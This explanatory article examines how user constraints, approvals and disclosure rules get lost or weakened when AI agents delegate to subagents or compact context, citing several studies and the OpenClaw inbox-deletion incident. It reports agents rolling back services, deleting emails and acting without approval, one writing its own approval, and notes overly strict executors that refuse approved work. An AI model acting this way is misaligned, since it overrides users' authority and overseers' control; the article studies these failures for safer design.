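# Preserving user preferences when AI agents delegate to other agents

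## How user wishes travel between agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking actions such as searching the web or buying a ticket and reading the results, until it judges the task finished. The agent that receives a user's request often splits it up and starts other agents to do the parts, so the user communicates only with the first agent. Preserving the user's preferences means that the agent that sends the email or pays the bill still acts as the user would want, even though it has had no direct contact with the user.

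The *orchestrator* is the agent that receives the request and assigns its parts. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent has started to do part of a task, and it can start subagents of its own. The *principal*, or user, is the person they all act for. A model can act only on its *context*, which is everything it can read when it produces its next output, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier actions. A subagent has its own context, so the orchestrator writes it a *brief*, a text that tells it what to do. In a *handoff*, one agent passes work to the next, along with the brief and any other material. A *delegation chain* is the sequence of agents from the one the user spoke to down to the one that acts.

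In a narrower sense, "handoff" means that one agent transfers all control to another. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in OpenAI's experimental framework Swarm, where the second agent continues with a few shared variables and no coordinator remains to notice if the task goes wrong. In the products below, the orchestrator remains, collects the subagent's result and answers the user.

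Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a trip to a work event. They prefer rail to flying unless rail adds over three hours, and they will spend at most $900. They want the assistant to hold tickets but not buy them until the user approves. They have a medical appointment around the same time and do not want the event's organisers to know about it. They have always chosen quiet hotels but have never stated this preference. The assistant starts a travel subagent to plan the journey, and the travel subagent starts a booking subagent.

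### Why systems delegate

Developers let agents delegate mainly to keep contexts short. Search results, logs and failed attempts pile up in a long conversation, and models work less reliably as this material buries the useful parts. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, recommends moving such noisy work to subagents that return only a summary, which keeps the main conversation clear for "defining requirements, constraints, and decisions". This is sensible advice, but the subagents don't receive those requirements unless an agent passes them on.

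Subagents can also work at the same time, each from its own version of the job. One might look up trains while another compares hotels. OpenAI's multi-agent interface for developers defaults to three subagents at once, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allows twenty.

To reduce cost, Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the documentation for an agent called Hermes, suggests using an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for the workers, because subagents typically use most of a run's tokens and a well-specified subtask rarely needs the best model. The saving therefore depends on the quality of the specification, which the weaker model has to interpret. In OpenAI's multi-agent interface, however, subagents share the orchestrator's model, and in Claude Code a user-defined subagent runs on its parent's model unless someone chooses another.

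The same vendors advise against delegation when each step depends directly on the one before, or when several phases of a task share a lot of context. The trip is a borderline case by that standard. Looking up trains and looking up hotels are separate jobs, but the $900 limit and the need to wait for approval apply to the trip as a whole. The price of the train determines how much is left for the hotel.

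Most of the detailed documentation concerns coding. In March 2026, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, listed seven coding products with subagents and called the pattern widely supported. Personal assistants have followed. Zhu and colleagues describe hundreds of thousands of people connecting the open-source agent OpenClaw to their email, calendars and files within weeks of its release, and list travel planning among the tasks users delegate.

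### What a subagent receives

Zhu and colleagues call the interface between orchestrator and subagent "fundamentally a prompt". The orchestrator describes the job in ordinary language and the subagent interprets it. This makes delegation flexible, but a correct handoff depends on how well a model writes. There is no typed contract, meaning a form with required fields that software could check. Hermes, for example, can check a subagent's answer against a fixed format and send the errors back once for correction, but it passes the job to the subagent in two free-text fields, one for the goal and one for the context.

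In the simplest setup, the subagent gets only those two fields. Nous Research warns about this under the heading "Subagents Know Nothing" and contrasts a bad brief with a good one. The bad brief, "Fix the error", is useless to a subagent that has never seen the error. The good one names the file, the line, the probable cause and the version of the programming language. A good brief like this contains everything the subagent needs to succeed at the task. For the trip, that would be the city, the dates and the traveller's name, and a booking subagent could use them to produce a valid ticket without knowing about the $900.

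A second common arrangement adds standing instruction files, which a user or organisation writes once and the system loads at the start of each session. Hermes passes a project's instruction files to its subagents whenever it is working in a project directory, and Claude Code passes them to most subagents. As of late November 2026, an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with its own system prompt, the main agent's brief, the standing files (named CLAUDE.md), a snapshot of the state of the code and any skills (packaged instructions) listed in its definition. It does not receive the conversation or the notes about the user that the main agent keeps between sessions. This is true even when the user calls a subagent by name, because the user's message still goes to the main agent, which writes the brief.

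Standing files work well for wishes that stay the same from task to task. If the user had once written "always ask before spending my money" in such a file, the booking subagent would probably receive that instruction. The $900 limit applies only to this trip, and the user mentioned it this morning, so the subagent will receive it only if the brief includes it.

Even the standing files do not reach every subagent. Claude Code's built-in subagents for exploring and planning skip them to save time and money, and a user can switch the files off for other subagents. Anthropic reasons that most rules need not reach the subagent because the main agent still has the full rules when it reads the results, and it advises users to restate any rule the subagent does need. This reasoning holds for a subagent that only looks things up, but not for one that acts, because it may have already spent the user's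 money on a ticket by the time the main agent reads the result.

The third arrangement is to copy the conversation. A *fork* is a subagent that starts with everything its parent has read, including the user's own words. In Claude Code, a fork has the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as its parent. It costs less than a fresh subagent that needs the same background, because the system can reuse text it has already processed. During the year, Claude Code began to let Claude start forks on its own initiative by default. Soldani (2026), who checked the product's behaviour against its documentation on 12 November, reports in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that this became the default in the interactive terminal with version 2.1.232 and almost everywhere else with 2.1.302. Older descriptions, in which a subagent always starts blank unless the user asks for a fork, are out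 of date.

OpenAI handles the same choice with a parameter called `fork_turns`, which sets how much of the conversation a new subagent receives. OpenAI's built-in instructions leave the decision to the orchestrator, and the sample call in the documentation passes the whole conversation. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, one user blamed inherited history for using up 2.6 times the expected allowance overnight. Another, who had gone through the source code of Codex, later reported that "all" is the default there. The changelog of Trellis, a third-party tool that works with Codex, gives the same default. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* also includes forking, which happens automatically when an agent starts a subagent without naming a type.

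In both leading products, a model determines case by case how much of what the user said reaches the next agent. Users can override it. In Claude Code, they can forbid forks or start one themselves. In Codex, at the time of the forum thread, they could only write an instruction asking for something other than the default.

Claude Code lets subagents start further subagents, by default to three layers below the main conversation. But a fork cannot start another fork, so only the first layer can inherit the user's conversation. In the trip example, this means the booking subagent has not read the user's request, whether or not the travel subagent is a fork. If the travel subagent is a fork, it has read everything the user said, but it must start the booking subagent fresh, from a brief. If the travel subagent began fresh, the booking subagent can be a fork of it, but will inherit a conversation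 in which the user never took part. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on depth, and the whole conversation could in principle reach the last agent if every agent along the way passed all of it on.

Subagents receive tools much more reliably than they receive the user's wishes. In OpenAI's multi-agent interface, every agent in the tree has the tools the developer set up for the request. In a related OpenAI product for longer sessions, subagents inherit connections to outside services and the credentials for them. Claude Code subagents inherit most of the main agent's tools unless their definition narrows the list. In a system like this, the booking subagent would inherit the means to pay when it started, but would know about the spending limit only if another agent had written it down.

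The brief can be hard to inspect afterwards. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript on the user's machine for 30 days by default. In OpenAI's multi-agent interface, messages between agents reach the developer's application encrypted, so the developer cannot check whether the brief included the $900 by reading it.

### Five kinds of wish

The user's five wishes about the trip are of different kinds, and a brief that treats them alike will get some of them wrong. A *soft preference* is a wish that the user would trade against other wishes. A *constraint* must hold whatever the user would gain by breaking it. A *reserved action* requires the user's approval before an agent takes it, and a *disclosure rule* limits who may learn a piece of information. A *habit* is an unstated wish that shows only in the user's past choices.

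| Kind of wish | In the trip | What goes against it | What would excuse an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft preference | Rail rather than flying, unless rail adds over three hours | Flying when the train was a little slower and nothing else favoured the plane | A large enough gain elsewhere |
| Constraint | At most $900 | Any total above $900 | Nothing, unless the user changes the limit |
| Reserved action | Hold tickets, do not buy them | Any purchase before approval, even of the ideal ticket | The user's approval |
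| Disclosure rule | The organisers must not hear of the medical appointment | The organisers learning of it, by any route | The user's permission to tell them |
| Unstated habit | Quiet hotels | Hard to say without knowing the reason for the habit | Depends on that reason |

The user prefers rail if it adds no more than three hours to the trip. They have not said how much more they would pay for it, so if the train costs $150 more than the flight but is within the budget, the agent has to judge. The three-hour limit is also open to interpretation. Suppose the train takes five and a half hours and the flight takes one and a half, or three and a half with the transfers and the queue at security. Rail adds two hours door to door, so the user should take the train by that measure, but it adds four hours by the timetables, which would mean flying.

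The spending limit is simpler when a single agent handles the whole trip. When the work is split, no subagent can check the limit from its own part, because the limit applies to the trip as a whole. A $380 hotel is within the limit if the tickets cost $450, but not if they cost $550.

A reserved action differs from a constraint because the user wants it to happen eventually, but only after they approve it. If the assistant buys a train ticket on Monday and the user approves the purchase on Tuesday, the assistant has committed a breach, even if the train and price are right. Inspecting the finished booking won't show whether the user had approved it. Only the user can give that approval. Claude Code has part of this built in. When an action is waiting for the user's permission, a message from another agent does not count as that permission, and a subagent's report reaches the main agent under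 a header stating that any claim of approval inside it carries no authority from the user.

However, these safeguards apply to particular tool calls, and a wish the user voiced in conversation does not automatically become a permission rule. Soldani notes that since version 2.1.283, sessions in the terminal and VS Code start by default in a mode where a classifier judges the agents' actions in place of the user. A purchase might then go through without a prompt. If a prompt does appear and the user gives an answer that lasts beyond the one call, the permission covers the whole session, including the main conversation, so a user who meant to approve only one ticket purchase may have approved more.

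Stating a disclosure rule can reveal the secret it is meant to protect. Any agent that reads "Do not tell the organisers about the medical appointment" learns about the appointment. Often the delegating agent can leave the fact out. If the appointment means that the user cannot leave before noon on Thursday, the booking subagent needs only the time, and it cannot disclose a reason it was never given. A fork, however, inherits the fact along with everything else. Any agent that has the fact also needs the rule, and needs to know whom the rule covers. Here the user named the organisers but did not say whether the hotel could be told.

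The other four items in the list differ in what they demand, while a habit is set apart by how others learn of it, so an agent has to guess how much it matters to the user. A user whose past hotels were all quiet may sleep badly and be willing to pay for silence. Or they may never have thought about noise, and chose those hotels because they were near the client's office or were the cheapest their employer's travel policy allowed. It is usually reasonable to treat a habit as a soft preference, but someone who has only ever booked hotels with step-free access may use a wheelchair, which would make that access a constraint they have never had occasion to mention.

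Habitual preferences are also the most likely to be missing from a subagent's context. Zhu and colleagues observe that people who use an agent for weeks or months expect it to remember their preferences, and products increasingly keep notes to do this. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent does not receive the main agent's notes. A user can give a subagent its own memory, which Anthropic says might include preferences and corrections, among other things, but that memory starts empty.

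How firmly a user means something is separate from how firmly a system enforces it. Soldani calls a written instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control, which is a useful warning about software. By the definitions above, though, the $900 limit is a constraint because of what the user meant, even if it is only a sentence in a brief and nothing enforces it. Soldani's checklist for a brief includes the exact question, the permitted sources, the tools and actions allowed, the format of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The spending limit and the ban on buying would fit under those headings. The liking for trains would fit less easily, and none of the headings covers who may be told what.

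### "I'd rather you didn't email them"

Suppose the user adds, "I'd rather you didn't email the organisers." This is phrased as a soft preference, but English speakers also use "I'd rather" as a polite way to say no, and the sentence could have at least four of the five readings. The user could prefer a phone call but accept email, or could be banning email outright. They could mean "not until I've had a look at what you're sending", which makes email a reserved action. Or they may be worried about what the organisers will find out, in which case a phone call is just as bad and the sentence is really a disclosure rule.

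To distinguish these readings, the assistant could ask whether it should send an email if that were the only way to keep the user's place at the event, whether an email would be all right once the user had seen the draft, and whether a phone call would be any better. An agent that can ask the user should probably do so. Let *p* be the chance that the user meant the sentence as a refusal, *L* the harm done by an unwanted email and *c* the nuisance of being asked. Sending without asking makes sense only if *p* × *L* is smaller than *c*. If being asked is as bad for the user as losing a dollar, and an unwanted email is as bad as losing fifty, the agent should ask unless it thinks the chance of a refusal is below 2%. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but *L* stays high because an email cannot be unsent.

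The wording of a polite request doesn't settle whether it is a firm requirement or a soft preference, so the agent also has to consider what happens if it guesses wrong. If a user says "I'd rather not sit by the window," a wrong guess does little harm, so the agent can treat the wish as a soft preference and continue with the booking. An agent that stopped to ask about every polite phrase would hand the work back to the user.

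In a delegation chain, the agent that faces a choice may be unable to ask the user about it. An ordinary Claude Code subagent has no tool for asking the user a question, so it can only guess, or stop and report back to the agent that started it. The assistant heard the user's sentence and can still ask, so it is in the best position to settle what the user meant. When it writes "avoid email" or "do not email" in the brief, it chooses an interpretation, whether or not it notices. The booking subagent reads only the chosen wording and cannot know that another reading was possible.

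## How a handoff weakens what the user asked for

A handoff can lose a requirement in two ways. The brief can omit it, or state it in a form that no longer restricts what the subagent does. Suppose a user wants to approve a train ticket before the assistant buys it. If the brief asks for a ticket on Thursday afternoon and doesn't mention approval, the subagent has no reason to wait. If the brief says "the user will want to sign off on this at some point", the subagent knows about the approval but may still buy the ticket without it.

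*The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes two matched runs that show the effect of omitting an instruction. An agent had to prepare the recovery of a live service after a failed deployment. Its instructions told it not to roll the service back itself, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. Compaction then replaced the agent's long history with a shorter summary so that it could keep working. In one run, the summary included the goal, the failed check and the fact that a direct rollback was available, but left out the prohibition, and the agent rolled the service back without permission. In the other run, the summary also included the prohibition, and the same model reported the failed check and asked the release owner what to do. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens. The summary in the bad run was accurate and contained everything the agent needed to finish the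 job, so someone checking it for errors would have found none.

Anyone who knows about the $900 can spot its omission by searching the brief, but a weakened instruction is harder to catch because the search still finds it. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (May 2026) introduced the term *constraint drift* for a loss of "operational force", in which a constraint still appears in a prompt or summary but the agents no longer act on it. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) covers a variant that affects disclosure rules, in which a summary keeps a private fact but drops the limit on who may hear it.

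### Mentioned but no longer binding

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a handoff can preserve. Information has *semantic availability* if the next agent can still find it, and *operational preservation* if it still limits what that agent may do. In the paper's example, a company wants to send a vendor summary to outsiders before a deadline, but the required security review has not approved it. A reviewing agent notices this. The agent that writes the handoff calls the approval "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway, although nobody has since granted permission.

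The study is about *blockers*, conditions that rule out an action until someone resolves them. The user's reserved actions are blockers. Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields, which the table fills in for their example and for the trip.

| Field | Meaning | Vendor summary | Train ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | What may not go ahead | Do not send the summary | Do not buy the ticket |
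| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Approval from security review | The user's approval of this ticket |
| Responsible authority | Who can resolve it | The security reviewers | The user, and no other agent |
| Fallback | What to do meanwhile | Request approval | Hold the ticket and report the price |

All four fit into one line, such as "Hold the ticket, don't buy it until the user has approved it, and send me the price so I can ask them." A short handoff can therefore keep the user's request intact. A longer one can still lose part of it, for example by mentioning approval in several sentences without making the purchase depend on it.

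The four fields suit reserved actions best. A spending limit fits if one treats the user's agreement to a higher limit as the prerequisite. A soft preference doesn't fit, because work can continue without meeting it. If the user likes trains, operational preservation would mean that the booking subagent gives that preference about as much weight as the user did. A brief could overstate the preference ("trains only") as easily as understate it. The experiments so far have tested only binding requirements, so they don't show whether handoffs preserve the weight of soft preferences.

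### Five ways to weaken a blocker

Sun and colleagues built synthetic office tasks in which someone wants something done but an approval is missing or does not apply. The tasks involve restricted documents, exports of customer data, sharing outside the company, policy exceptions, changes to audit logs, and approvals that cover less than they seem to. Each episode has three stages. First, a model acting as reviewer reads the full record and identifies the blocker. A second model call writes the handoff, which contains some text, a recommended action and a few status fields. A third call, the executor, then reads the handoff and picks an action from a list. The executor cannot see the full policy or the hidden approval record, so it is in much the same position as a subagent that starts from a brief.

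The main experiment has 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, so a failure to notice it cannot explain what happened later. In the control conditions, the handoff carried the blocker forward unchanged, and the executor never took a forbidden action. In the other conditions, the second call applied one of five kinds of transformation when writing the handoff. For each kind, the table gives the condition that damaged the handoff most, with an invented sentence to show how it might look in the trip.

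| Transformation | How it might look in the trip | Handoffs with a deactivated blocker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several simulated handoffs | "Book travel to the event, tickets on hold for now." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral: leaving the approval to the next agent | "Check about approval if you think it's needed." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence: repeating that the risk is low | "We all agree this fare is safe to take." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
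| Plan assimilation: putting the plan ahead of the blocker | "Buy by Friday, and get the user's sign-off along the way." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution: pointing to an earlier case | "The user approved a ticket like this last month." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

*Deactivation* here means that the handoff no longer makes the action wait for the blocker. This can happen when a handoff drops a field or turns the requirement into a caveat, so the percentages mix omission with weakening. The study's field-by-field counts roughly separate the two. Under compression over several handoffs, the prerequisite was lost in 73.6% of cases, so lost content accounts for much of the damage. Under repeated low-risk framing, the prerequisite was lost in only 37.5% of handoffs, but the blocker was deactivated in 76.4%. At least 38.9% of all handoffs under this framing therefore kept the prerequisite but did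 not make the action wait for it.

Compression deactivated more blockers than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This may be because heavy compression removes the encouragement to proceed along with the reasons to stop, whereas ownership deferral gives the executor a decision to make and something that looks like permission. In one of the study's examples, an old memory note still looks like authorisation, and the duty to check it passes to the executor without being assigned to anyone by name. A milder form of compression, which kept the record's fields, led to no forbidden actions but still deactivated 27.8% of blockers, a loss that counting only forbidden actions would miss.

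These rates do not estimate how often ordinary agents weaken a blocker, because the researchers chose conditions that put pressure on it, such as a deadline placed ahead of it. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, which partly explains why weakened wording led to forbidden actions. In the compression condition, one model simulated the "several handoffs" in a single response. A separate comparison of summaries is a little closer to ordinary use. A light summary deactivated 25.0% of blockers and caused no forbidden actions. A "normal" summary, with two simulated steps, deactivated all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of 48 episodes. Harsher versions added talk of a consensus to deliver and raised forbidden actions to around 80%.

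The damage seems real, however often it happens. Five other models judged 240 of the handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. By majority vote, they found a deactivated blocker in 90% of the transformed or partly repaired handoffs and in under 2% of the intact ones. They agreed much less with the study's automatic checker on whether a handoff still named the responsible authority, so that field's numbers are the least reliable. When the researchers rebuilt the three stages in two widely used agent frameworks, ownership deferral deactivated the blocker in six of eight episodes in AutoGen and five of eight in LangGraph.

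### Repairing the handoff or changing its reader

A system designer can respond to this damage by putting the lost information back or by making the next agent more careful. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 64 damaged handoffs. Each version went through two executor setups, for 128 runs.

| Change | Deactivation in the handoff | Executor recognises the blocker | Forbidden actions |
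|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 0% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Tell the executor to check visible authorisation | 95.3% | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Give the executor a strict authorisation rule | 95.3% | 85.9% | 0% |

Restoring all four fields removed the forbidden actions. Deactivation was zero by definition, because the researchers counted any handoff with all four fields inserted as preserved, but the executor's behaviour is an empirical result. Besides adding four sentences, the repair updated the status fields and replaced the recommended action with the safe fallback, so the executor no longer had a recommendation to resist.

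In a companion test, the researchers generated fresh handoffs from matched tasks and added one field at a time to see which mattered most. With no repair, the executor took the forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Adding only the prerequisite, which identifies the missing approval, lowered the rate just to 73.4%. Naming the responsible authority lowered it to 21.9%, and giving the fallback lowered it to 10.9%. The stop label alone brought it to zero. The executor's instructions about caveats must explain part of this, but in a brief, "The user hasn't approved the ticket yet" is still much weaker than "do not buy the ticket", even though a human travel agent would probably treat them alike.

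The stop label is only a partial fix, however. A booking subagent that receives only "do not buy" has no instructions on whether to hold the ticket, whom to ask, or what would allow it to continue. It avoids the breach but may leave the user with no ticket.

The authorisation prompts worked by changing what the executor does when permission is unclear, not by repairing the damaged handoff. Under the original instructions, the executor goes ahead despite a vague remark about approval. With an authorisation check, it looks for permission before acting, and because a damaged handoff rarely contains any, it stops. The check works even though it does not recover what the user or the reviewer had required. In these runs the executor could also see the proposed action alongside a list of fallbacks, which made a safe choice easier to find.

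The booking subagent can behave well at this point even if the handoff weakened the user's request. If it passes the same text to an agent with no such prompt, or saves it as a note for next week, the next agent to read it starts from the weakened version. A test that checks only the final action would miss this.

The experiment also can't measure the downside of the caution it produces, because every task had an unresolved blocker. An executor that refused everything would have scored perfectly. If the user approves the train ticket but the assistant's brief mentions the approval only vaguely, a strict booking subagent would ask again, and the fare might be gone by the time the user answers.

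### When the rule arrives and the fact does not

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) measured errors in both directions. Their benchmark, Fiducia-bench, simulates a bank's checks on customer identity and possible money laundering. An agent has to decide when to request documents, freeze an account or *escalate* a case (refer it for further review). In the main comparison, every agent could read the bank's whole policy manual, so no rules could be lost between agents. The facts that made a rule apply could still be lost, because one agent might discover a fact that another had to act on.

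The benchmark has 100 task variants, generated from five scenarios. Li and Wang ran them on three architectures with the same tools and policy. In the simplest, a single agent does everything. In the pipeline, an intake agent, a research agent and a deciding agent work in turn, each passing only a written summary to the next. In the third, an orchestrator assigns work to subagents with limited tools and sees only their written reports. The table covers facts that had to cross two handoffs in the multi-agent architectures, and includes only cases in which an agent had discovered the fact.

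| Model | Facts lost, single agent | Facts lost, pipeline | Facts lost, orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

Qwen2.5-32B is an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and gpt-4.1-mini is a stronger model from OpenAI. The single agent scores zero by design, because it has no handoff where a fact could be lost. For the other two architectures, a fact counted as surviving only if particular identifying words appeared in every handoff. This measures omission, so a handoff that mentioned the fact as an afterthought would pass, though one that expressed it in unexpected words might fail.

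Two of the five scenarios call for opposite decisions. In one, a company has a hidden owner, and the agent should identify the owner, check them against the bank's lists and escalate. In the other, a customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, meaning someone whose public role calls for extra checks. The customer's date of birth and nationality differ from that person's, and the policy accepts two documented differences as proof of a false match, so the agent should approve the customer without escalating.

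With Qwen2.5-32B and subagents, the fact about the owner went missing in 8 of the 10 cases where an agent had found it, and the owner went unchecked. The facts that cleared the innocent customer went missing in 14 of 16, and the deciding agent escalated a case it should have closed. Leaving out facts made the system too lax with one customer and too strict with the other. Using both scenarios also prevents an agent from passing the benchmark by escalating everything, since that passes the first scenario but fails the second.

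On the trip, either the subagents or the assistant could also leave out something the other needs. If the hotel subagent finds a $90 fee that guests pay at the desk but leaves it out of its report, the assistant may approve a total that breaks the $900 limit, even though it has the limit. If the assistant doesn't tell the booking subagent that the user has already approved the ticket, the subagent waits unnecessarily to book it.

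The 85% is uncertain because it comes from 26 cases, all variants of the two mirrored scenarios. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 94%, but the true uncertainty is wider because variants of one scenario resemble each other. For the pipeline, 9 of 16 gives an interval of roughly 33% to 77%. Li and Wang note that gpt-4.1-mini shows the same ordering of architectures, but its 3% and 6% each represent one lost fact, so they are no evidence of an ordering. The difference between the two models when they use subagents is much better supported.

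The agents also did badly at the whole job. Only 8 of the 596 episodes in the main grid (1.3%) ended with the task done, the right decision about escalation and no serious breach of policy. Nearly half stopped early, and the single agent hardly ever succeeded either. The experiment shows that facts go missing at handoffs, but it cannot show how much this harms a system that would otherwise get the answer right. Li and Wang say they need a model that can pass the tasks alone to measure that.

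An agent can also add a requirement or permission that never existed. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) examined summaries that two small open-weight models wrote for their own successors. On new test cases, 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that the record contradicted, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. In one false-permission case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary recorded a conditional approval. The successor made the change in two of four reruns, and in none after Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Across all the false-permission cases in the main follow-up tests, the replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although Chu decided to pool these results only after seeing them. For invented restrictions, the preplanned test showed no clear effect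 on how often the successor asked for confirmation.

### Will better models remove the problem?

Losses at the handoff may be temporary, caused by models that cannot keep track of what matters over a long job. If so, a better orchestrator would write better briefs. The drop from 85% to 6% in Li and Wang's experiment supports this view, and they call the drawbacks of splitting up the work "partly a moving target as models improve". Both models they used were already old in 2026.

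*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from newer models. An orchestrator builds a software agent for a simulated client and delegates the coding to a subagent through two free-text fields, much like those in Hermes. The client's files will arrive in a field called `file_data`. The orchestrator has this name, but the subagent gets it only if the orchestrator writes it down, and without it the finished program cannot read the files. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed the name on in all 18 relevant builds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each failed to pass it on in 4 of 18, and three weaker models failed in 6 to 8.

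No losses in 18 builds is still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 15%. A field name is also easier to preserve than a user's limit. The program will fail without the field name, so an orchestrator has good reason to treat it as part of the task, whereas a booking can go through without the user's $900 limit.

Strong models also copy instructions well. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on a brief of twelve facts, including prohibitions, telling them to restate it in full each time. After six handoffs, a strong model retained at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters retained between 61% and 82%. But an orchestrator that divides up the planning of a trip has to decide which parts of the request each subagent needs, rather than copy the whole request. Zeng suggests that severe loss requires either a weak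 model or a task that changes the content along the way.

In other results, more capable models do not consistently do better. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro deactivated 70.4% of blockers across all conditions, against 22.7% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4 did best, at 2.9%, but with extended reasoning switched on it deactivated 17.6%. Those two rates represent only 2 and 12 of 68 handoffs. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol lost the user's constraint in 44.7% of runs, against 1.2% for the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, though the loss rarely affected Sol's actions.

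A more capable model may also have the same problem on harder tasks. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had a series of agents play small games with hidden rules, each leaving a 300-character note for the next. All six models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, learned less this way than a single agent that kept its whole history. The handoffs did not reduce learning in games that a model could work out within two attempts, and reduced it most in games at the edge of the model's ability, so with a stronger model, the loss appeared in harder games. The agents had to discover these rules, whereas the user states the $900 outright. The closest parallel in the trip is the habit of booking quiet hotels, because the assistant has to infer the reason for it before it can pass that reason on.

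Much of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. The results that favour better models test for omission, by checking whether a particular fact or name is still present. Sun and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also count requirements that survive in weakened form, and on that measure the stronger model sometimes does worse. This would make sense if omission is mostly a failure to keep track of details, while weakening involves a judgement that the approval is a formality or that the next agent can sort it out. A capable model can also make that judgement and write it up fluently. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle the point, and neither the blocker experiment nor Fiducia-bench appears to have a published replication on models released in the second half of 2026.

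## What summaries keep and what they drop

An orchestrator can lose a user's preference before it briefs a subagent. Planning a trip may take hours of searching, which can fill the orchestrator's context and trigger compaction. Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, usually written by the same model. If the summary omits the user's $900 limit, the orchestrator can't include that limit when it later briefs the travel subagent. A forked subagent would also lack the limit, because it copies the orchestrator's context after compaction.

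### An inbox too big for the context

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent then began trashing and archiving hundreds of emails. In the post that Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* repeats her account, so all three sources rely on her for both the events and their cause. The lost instruction can't be the whole explanation, since the agent continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop.

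*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with a simulated inbox of 460 emails and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The software compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers collected 20 compacted conversations and continued each in five ways, using phrases such as "Keep going" that gave no permission to delete anything. No agent deleted an email before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction. In one case, the summary had also changed the job from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email.

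The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 runs, even though the summary prompt, the same one OpenClaw uses, has a section for the user's constraints and preferences. These rates are rough because the 100 runs used only 20 different summaries. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of runs with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval, and in another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the harm, but an agent can also disregard an instruction it has just read.

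### Facts outlast the rules about them

*Facts Without Rules* tested whether summaries lose rules more readily than other content. Each of its 36 scenarios has a short transcript containing facts the next agent needs, a private fact it does not need, and *boundary markers*, which are phrases such as "for the coordinator only" that limit how the next agent may use what it reads. One model wrote the handoff, and another graded every marker and every needed fact as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0). The survival score is the average of these grades.

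| Model writing the handoff | Markers, no hard word limit | Markers, 25-word limit | Needed facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The second column averages five styles of handoff. The study's headline result is that marker survival fell from about 0.80 to about 0.57. The closest match is DeepSeek's free-form summaries, where it fell from 0.78 to 0.58. In GPT-5-mini's, it fell from 0.98 to 0.69. A stronger model, labelled only "flagship", scored 0.53 for markers and 0.98 for facts under the 25-word limit, so the pattern isn't confined to small models. The three named models' short handoffs entirely omitted between 25% and 39% of the markers but none of the needed facts.

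The transcripts averaged only 29 words, so the 25-word limit required little cutting, yet GPT-5-mini cut the text by almost half and DeepSeek by nearly two-thirds. To check that their own short transcripts were not misleading, the researchers repeated the measurement on 493 agent records from PrivacyLens, a dataset built by others. Marker survival was lower there, at 0.47 in free-form summaries and 0.28 in short ones, while fact survival stayed at 0.94 or above.

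Summaries preserved some markers much better than others. Under the 25-word limit, prohibitions ("do not include this in the final report") scored 0.87 with GPT-5-mini and 0.68 with DeepSeek, and limits on the audience scored about 0.8 with both. Remarks about the source of information, such as "Alex told me this privately", scored 0.29 and 0.08. The dataset had only ten such remarks, so the exact scores mean little, but the gap is large. A user who says "between us, I have a hospital appointment that morning" may therefore get less protection than one who says "don't tell the organisers about my appointment", although a human assistant would understand both.

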